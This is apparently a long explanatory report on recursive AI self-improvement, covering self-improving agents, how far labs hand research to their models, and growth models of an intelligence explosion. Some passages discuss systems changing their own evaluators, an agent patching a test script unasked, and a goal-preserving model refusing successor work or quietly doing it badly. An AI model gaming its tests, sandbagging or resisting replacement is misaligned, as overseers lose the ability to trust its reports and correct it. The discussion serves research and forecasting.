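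During the eight-day run, AIDE² used one agent to improve another. The human-built agent wrote the changes and was not itself changed. To see whether an improved agent could take over this job, Srikanth and colleagues gave it to an agent from midway through the run, in what they call the ignition test. The new agent and the human-built one each did three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same code. Their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. With so few runs the test was inconclusive, and more would have been too expensive. AIDE² had produced a better research agent than the one it started with, but the test did not show that the new agent was better than the human-built one at improving agents.

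Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the researchers claim a better improver, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Without a common starting point, nobody can tell whether the later improver is better or just has an easier system to work on.

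Three of the four comparisons favoured the later improver, and the other gave mixed results. In one comparison, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised a score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the score of an identical copy by 7.2 points, almost 50% more. This is direct evidence of the feedback that the intelligence explosion argument depends on. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations to find out whether the gains amplify or fade.

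### Training code and the test itself

Other systems improve the process that trains a later model. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on Google's Gemini models, proposes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a small program that AI chips run repeatedly, 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent increase in speed shortens the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total training time.

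AlphaEvolve, which is based on Gemini, had therefore helped to train later Gemini models. But ten successive savings of 1 per cent would shorten training by less than 10 per cent, and a shorter training run leads to a better model only if the company uses the time saved for more training or experiments. By May 2026 AlphaEvolve was also contributing to the design of Google's next AI chips, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The chip work could matter more in the long run, although the chips must be manufactured before they can be used.

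Karpathy's autoresearch works on training code more directly. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes a setup in which a person writes the instructions, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, and the result of a short experiment determines whether to keep the edit. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is encouraging for AI companies, which also test ideas on small models before using them on large ones. But the agent itself did not improve, because the model it was helping to train was far too weak to take over its job.

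A-Evolve-Training ran the entire post-training of a model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training is the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of data. Chen, Wang and Qu consider A-Evolve-Training the closest published system to one that develops AI models from end to end. People set the objective and the range of options. Over several weeks and four rounds, the system then chose data and training methods, launched runs, read the results and decided what to keep, without human intervention. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and finished eighth out of about 4,000. Partway through, it found that candidates were setting records on its internal test without doing better on the external one, and it began to treat a high internal score as a warning.

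A-Evolve-Training could catch its mistake because it had an external score to compare with. A system that rewrites its own test may lose that comparison, and its scores can then rise because the test has become easier. In 14 of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, the system could change its evaluator, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside standard for the changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops agents and evaluators together because a fixed benchmark stops being useful once agents master it. It still checks each new evaluator against fixed objectives or human labels.

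AIDE² also changed a test, which its designers had not asked it to do. One scoring script crashed on all its cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was legitimate, but an agent that can make such a repair can usually also break a working test.

### Is the successor the same self?

When people learn something, they usually keep their memories and most of their aims. An AI system can keep either without the other. If a company trains a new model and retires the old one, the new model has different weights, and its goals, as far as it has any, come from its own training. The old model has been replaced, even if the new one has the same product name and reads the old one's notes. If an agent edits its scaffold but keeps its weights, stored memories and instructions, it is much more natural to say the same system has changed.

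The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between these cases. Each new agent inherits its parent's code and uses the same model, but the parent stays in the archive and can have more offspring. By the end of a run, many agents could equally be called the first agent's continuation. The experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead kept the tools and instructions but replaced the model.

Progress can accelerate whether or not successive models share memories or goals, as long as each model is better than the last at building models. Continuity between models matters more for safety. Tests of the present model are a better guide to the next one if the two are alike, although a very similar model would also inherit hidden faults. Continuity also matters for whether an AI would have any motive to build a successor. Memories are easy to copy as text, but goals are much harder to carry over because nobody can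 yet read them reliably from a model's weights.

### Reasons to improve and reasons to refrain

In 2008 Omohundro argued that almost any system with a goal will tend to improve itself, because a more capable system is more likely to achieve its goal. The argument applies whether the goal is to prove theorems or to make paperclips. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers counteract them. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same case and adds that an AI might not change itself in ways that people would like.

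Omohundro also argued that such a system will protect its goals from change, since a future version with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this drive can discourage self-improvement, because an improved AI threatens its original in much the same way that a superhuman AI threatens people. If the original cannot make sure that the improved version shares its goals, it has a strong reason not to create it.

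An AI that improves itself could lose its original goals, even if we call the improved version "the same AI". As Salib points out, an AI whose goals had shifted during an upgrade would not want to go back, because it would want to protect its new goals. The original might try to stop just before the shift, but it would probably need to understand its own internal workings far better than anyone now understands a neural network.

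Suppose an AI expects to achieve *V*, by its own standards, if it leaves itself unchanged, and a more capable successor with the same goals would achieve *W*. Let *p* be the probability that the successor has those goals. If a successor with other goals would achieve nothing of value to the original, building one is worth the risk when *p* is greater than *V*/*W*. If *W* is ten times *V*, the chance that the goals survive only has to be above 10 per cent. An AI that can already achieve nearly everything it wants would need to be almost certain that they survive. The threshold is higher still if a successor with other goals would undo the original's work.

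Salib's argument is therefore strongest for a secure AI with modest aims. It is weaker for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, because that AI has a low *V* and less to lose. It is also weaker for upgrades that barely change an AI's goals, such as running the same weights on more chips. An AI that does not care whether its goals survive has no reason to wait, so it might improve itself first.

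Salib does not claim that self-improvement can never happen. On Lawfare's podcast, he said that the danger is lower if AIs can understand the risk before they can improve themselves. Schmidhuber's machine avoids the conflict in another way, because it makes only changes that it can prove are better under its current utility function.

People decided that the systems in this section would work on improving themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that people wrote picks an agent and tells it to add a feature. In autoresearch, the agent follows a person's instructions. Their self-improvement is not evidence for Omohundro's drive, since the systems would do the same work without it. As Drexler argued, no part of the process needs to want improvement, and an AI company has commercial reasons to ask for a better model.

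Salib's argument concerns AIs with lasting goals of their own, so these systems do not refute it either. But they do limit how far we can rely on it. Current models can explain why a successor might not share its predecessor's goals, yet they help build successors when asked. They may have no lasting goals to protect, or they may put following instructions ahead of those goals. A model that did try to protect its goals could refuse the work or quietly do it badly. If the company noticed, it could retrain the model or give the job to another one, so over time the models that build successors would tend to be those that do not object.

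## How much of its own research does an AI lab now hand to its models?

If the whole lab counts as the self that improves, handing an engineer's work to a model is a change within that self. Several companies now publish figures on how far this has gone, and the figures look hard to reconcile. By mid-2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's researchers thought AI let them produce four times as much, and outside assessors later estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. AI also writes most new code at Google, yet in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its research.

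### Who writes the code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into the company's production code in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. If anything, the count is a little low, because it misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes code that no person typed. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of its code contributions in September at over 90 per cent.

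The volume of code also grew. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree.

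Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded, so the trend depends partly on its judgments. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would have taken a person two to three days.

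According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent by the time of the article, with human developers reviewing it. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

A company could truthfully report both that AI writes nearly all its code and that people take part in nearly every change. Suppose an engineer tells an agent what to change, the agent writes a hundred lines, and the engineer corrects one of them. AI has then written 99 per cent of the code, but the change still counts towards Google's 88 per cent.

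OpenAI has published a measure of use instead of authorship. The share of its research computing power that goes to internal coding has risen a hundredfold, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The rise shows how heavily OpenAI now relies on coding agents, but it reflects a drawback as much as a benefit, because chips that run agents are not available for experiments. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as writing that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems.

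Anthropic's most ambitious figure is its September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This is a more direct measure of who runs the research than a count of lines of code. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the result depends on how they applied the word "led". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data forward and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, though the record is short for such a long projection.

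### What staff think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the biases in such an estimate.

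Outside researchers were more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for the exact wording of the question and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

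Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful work the person produces. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

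The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them. The median respondent estimated that the gain in value was 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

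Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know its earlier research on such overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

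An example in Anthropic's report shows the difference between speed and value. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that would not otherwise have been done, so the company gained a more reliable service rather than saving four years of planned work.

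Experiments avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they have become hard to run. In METR's early-2025 study, developers overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage points. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for developers who had returned from the first study and by 4 per cent for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR nonetheless thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI may be missing from the sample. A controlled experiment has to forbid AI on some tasks, which gives people who depend on it good reason not to take part.

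METR (2026) analysed records of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that they finished those tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose to use an agent where it helps.

### From faster tasks to a faster lab

Suppose that AI makes 80 per cent of a lab's work ten times as fast and has no effect on the rest. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 8 days for the accelerated part and 20 for the remainder. It takes 28 days in all, so the lab works about 3.6 times as fast:

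1 ÷ (0.8/10 + 0.2) ≈ 3.6

The work AI does not help with now takes 20 of the 28 days. If AI becomes twice as fast at what it already does, the project shortens by only four days. If it instead learns to do half of that unaided work, also at ten times human speed, the project shortens by nine. From this point on, the lab gains more from a model that can do new kinds of research than from one that writes code faster.

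The calculation treats the mix of work as fixed, but researchers can change what they do when code takes less time to write. In a July note published by METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa allowed for this change when estimating what the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic implies. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as valuable as before and that researchers had spent half their time coding.

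If every result needed fixed amounts of code and other work, even code that took no time to write could only double a researcher's output, and nobody would have a use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests that people are using it in place of other work, perhaps by testing many ideas instead of thinking longer about which to test. It could also mean that much of the extra code is of little use, which Kwa's assumption rules out.

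A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, allows for this kind of substitution. If half the time is spent on coding, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Other versions of the calculation gave between 2.3 and 2.9. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. The result also depends on how much each line is worth, and if the extra code is worth only as much as a fourfold increase, output doubles.

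Researchers also need chips to run experiments. If progress depended equally on researchers and computing power, the same formula would turn a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output into progress about 1.7 times as fast. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the calculation doesn't show whether gains of this size could keep research accelerating. But in the same month, a lab could produce eight times as much code as before, get nearly three times as much output from its researchers, and progress less than twice as fast overall.

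### How fast the labs are moving

The most detailed outside evidence on overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

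METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that newer models Anthropic had not yet released raised it to 1.9.

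When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times what it was, 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have brought Anthropic to roughly 1.7 times its old pace.

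That is close to Anthropic's public statement in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

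The difference matters because a factor of two is the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and requires that the increase plausibly come from automation. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, concluded that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, agreeing that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finding it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

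METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure best, and progress on messier work could be slower. METR also drew on evidence that it found more informative than the benchmarks, though much of it was open to several interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, saying it could help competitors, so readers can examine the benchmark analysis but little else behind METR's judgement.

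Google DeepMind's account is different. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It finds that AI is automating some parts of the research while people remain involved. The news site Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

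On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug later models. Faisal notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

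Kavukcuoglu's remark may not contradict the October report. Research gets harder over time, so AI can be a major factor in progress even if it is only keeping the pace steady. The remark also covers work that the report does not, because Google had released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon. Faster releases are weak evidence of faster research, though, since the four models made different trade-offs between speed and depth. The safety report's finding on overall pace deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview, at least for the period the report covers.

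### Running experiments and choosing them

The fastest gains are on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. In Anthropic's training-speed test, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up less than a year later. Both models took the same test, so their results can be compared.

Anthropic's most impressive result on a whole project comes from AI safety research, where Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was how much they recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97 per cent. If those scores were 60 and 80, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

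The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared findings with one another. They needed 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, so the comparison does not show that they were more efficient per hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

A harder test is to invent something that others have already shown to be possible. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether agents could find a new training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human-made method, a model learns from its own past mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of its improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a published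 method is a success selected from many attempts, most of which go unreported. Even so, the agents fell far short on a task that AI researchers regularly accomplish.

Research also depends on many smaller decisions. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that could see how the session ended then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

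Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher's choice could be improved, which favours the models. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time. A lab that always followed the model would avoid some detours but give up many good decisions. To benefit, the lab has to know whether the researcher's choice is already strong, and for now that takes a researcher's judgement.

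*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests this judgement more directly. Models had to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. With so few pairs, luck typically shifts a score by about five points, so even the best model did only modestly better than guessing. The labels are also experts' opinions, and some proposals that experts dislike might turn out well.

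People therefore still do most of the work of choosing what is worth doing, and AI helps most after they have chosen. This may help explain why METR's respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

### Is the improvement lossy?

Nathan Lambert objects in *Lossy self-improvement* that friction will keep these gains from compounding. The results on invention and judgement support his point that automated research is too narrow. Duplicated work among agents may be easier to reduce, since those in the supervision project shared their findings as they went, though they worked on a single problem with a clear score. OpenAI's growing use of computing power for coding makes competition for chips a realistic concern.

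Anthropic's report addresses a closely related objection, that choosing problems matters more than all the work Claude can do. Anthropic argues that AI seldom advances through sudden insights. Major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. Claude is already good at this kind of work, so even if it never develops good judgement, each person can direct far more research than before. Anthropic also suspects that judgement will improve as other skills have, such as explaining why a joke is funny, which models once could not do.

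The reply explains persuasively why research can speed up while people still choose its direction, but it is less convincing about how long the speed-up will last. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and more code than people can easily review. If adding agents mainly gives the same few people more output to judge, each addition will help less than the one before. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

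METR's estimate of 1.9 is evidence that friction has not cancelled out the gains so far. It does not refute Lambert, because a single change of pace cannot show whether later gains will be larger. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran TASTE with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, which is a small piece of evidence for Lambert's view.

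## When would software research alone keep accelerating inside one lab?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Whether the pace will double again depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. Economists have a standard way to compare these two effects. It is simplest to apply to a lab whose researchers, chips and data stay fixed, so that any acceleration has to come from better software. Real labs also buy more chips as their revenue grows and borrow ideas from rivals, but leaving out those feedback loops shows how much acceleration better software could produce alone.

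### From the Jones model to a condition for acceleration

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model of innovation in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which they write as *A*. *A* doubles when a lab can train an AI model to the same level of ability with half the computing power. By one simple measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as the 2019 language model GPT-2, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

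The amount by which *A* rises each year is *Ȧ*, pronounced "A dot". In Jones's model it depends on *L*, the amount of research labour, and on *A* itself:

*Ȧ* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among people. It equals one if twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and it is lower if they get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

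Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as *A* rises. With β at one half, for example, the growth rate halves each time *A* quadruples. An industry with a positive β can keep its growth rate steady only by hiring more and more researchers. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found this pattern in 2020 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

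Cunningham and colleagues express the same idea using elasticities, so it doesn't depend on Jones's exact equation. The elasticity ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when *A* is 1 per cent higher and nothing else changes. In Jones's equation it equals 1 − β.

AI adds a second route from *A* to *Ȧ*. Let *C* stand for the capability of the lab's models. Better algorithms raise *C* even on the same chips, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of two elasticities. One is ε(*C*, *A*), the percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency. The other is ε(*Ȧ*, *C*), the percentage by which discovery speeds up when capability is 1 per cent higher. Adding the two routes gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

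ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

To see why the threshold is one, suppose that a lab's algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If discovery also becomes 1 per cent faster, the growth rate stays the same, because *A* and the yearly addition to it have grown in proportion. If discovery becomes 1.1 per cent faster, the growth rate rises slightly, and the next gain raises it again. This would happen in a lab with ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) = 0.4, ε(*C*, *A*) = 1.4 and ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) = 0.5, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1. The two routes contribute 0.4 and 0.7, so neither could sustain an acceleration without the other.

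If the sum is below one, the lab's algorithms keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate unless the lab adds people or chips.

### How much more productive must each model make research?

Nobody has a good measurement of ε(*Ȧ*, *C*), so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into terms that are easier to estimate. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, or *R*. The condition becomes:

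return to research × ε(*R*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

The return to research, λ/β in Jones's notation, is the percentage by which *A* eventually rises for each 1 per cent increase in research effort, allowing for the fact that further improvements get harder to find. The middle term is the percentage by which research effort rises for each 1 per cent increase in capability. The product of the three terms is the loop's reproduction number.

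Past growth gives an estimate of the return. *A* grows steadily only if rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of *R* equals β times the growth rate of *A*. The return, λ/β, is therefore the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental computing power have all tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

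For ε(*C*, *A*), they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training computing power. If capability is measured as the exponential of the index, the relationship between computing power and index scores implies a value of 6.5, which means each doubling of efficiency or computing power adds about four and a half points to the index. A different scale would change the 6.5, but it would change ε(*R*, *C*) by the same factor in the opposite direction, so the result would be the same.

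With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, ε(*R*, *C*) has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the gains AI seems to have delivered so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. If research has since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey of its own staff suggested, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. At 15 per cent a point, 16 points would have made research at least nine times as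 productive.

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold figure is a self-assessment, refers to the stronger Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, and covers only people's work. If staff account for a third of research effort, in line with a 2024 estimate of their share of development costs, making them four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

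But an average doesn't show whether the response has changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How fragile is the verdict?

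The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Two later estimates cover the whole process of making a model. One puts progress at 3.5x a year, and the other, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI in 2026, at 10x. A fourth estimate, for pretraining at the largest scales, is 2.5x a year.

The following table shows this report's own calculation. It changes the rate of algorithmic progress and keeps the rest of Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, including a threefold yearly rise in research effort.

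| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At 10 times a year, the threshold drops below the 9 per cent that the fourfold gain implies, so the conclusion reverses. The crossover is at around seven times a year, well within the range of published estimates. The higher estimate is arguably the right one here, because the index scores finished models, and much of their ability comes from later stages of training.

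That is not enough to conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is under way. At 10 times a year, research would still have to be a little over three times as productive as it was 16 points earlier. Kwa estimates 2.8 times for Anthropic's researchers, which is just under that threshold, and METR's survey respondents reported gains in value well below it. If algorithms have improved faster than people thought, each step may also have added less capability than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold again.

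Research effort may have grown faster too. The share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If effort has been rising much faster than threefold a year, the labs have been getting less progress per unit of effort, and the return is lower than the table shows. On present data, the calibration can't establish which side of the line a lab is on, so it is most useful as a list of what to measure.

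### What full automation would change

The calibration describes labs where people still do much of the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the point when AI can do all the research. They ask whether software would then keep improving faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

The test uses a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. A doubling of software means the same chips can do twice as much AI research, either because the AI researchers need less computing power or because they are better. If *r* is above one, progress accelerates.

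Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary lab that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then last two months, three months, and four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second lasts a month and a half and the third about five weeks. Research gets harder in both cases, but the lab speeds up only in the second, because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by only half.

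Forethought's *r* is the same quantity as the return to research. Under full automation, a 1 per cent gain in software brings a 1 per cent gain in AI labour, so the other two terms of Cunningham's condition multiply to one, compared with a little under 0.6 today on Cunningham's figures. A lab with a return of exactly 1 could therefore automate all its research and reach a reproduction number of one without its progress accelerating.

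The estimates of *r* come mostly from other areas of software. In computer vision, where the data are best, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson then raise the figure because the estimates exclude improvements made after the main training run and entirely new capabilities, each of which might double *r*. Their best guess for AI research is between 1 and 4.

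Most of the difference between 1.4 and 4 comes from those adjustments, which are informed guesses. The computer vision estimate is also about the cost of training a model, while the imaginary lab gets its extra researchers from lower running costs. Training and running costs have tended to fall at similar rates, but making a successor cheaper to train does not automatically let the lab run more copies of it.

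A lab that failed the test for acceleration could still make extremely rapid progress for a year, at a time when its models could already do all its research. Suppose full automation brings the doubling time of software down to one month. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and from the fifth onwards, each takes less than a week.

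### Do the chips hold the researchers back?

Real AI research uses a great deal of computing power to run experiments, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that software research alone could keep accelerating. An imaginary lab whose output depends only on its researchers' work leaves this out.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two thirds of spending on AI research goes on computing power and one third on people. If these shares also reflect how much each contributes to progress, multiplying the researchers while the chips stay fixed has only a third of the effect. They therefore divide their estimates of *r* by three, which puts all of them below one. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 would become roughly 0.3 to 1.3, and only the top of that range would still allow an acceleration.

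According to Ho and Whitfill, the data used to estimate *r* leave out some relevant research. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses university research. If university research has grown more slowly than company research, total effort has grown more slowly than the company data suggest, and the true return for the field is higher. The implication is less favourable for a lab working alone, because some of the progress its staff seem to have produced came from outside.

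The division by three assumes a fixed and fairly moderate degree of substitution between researchers and chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If salaries rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more computing power per employee. A high σ means that researchers and chips can easily replace each other.

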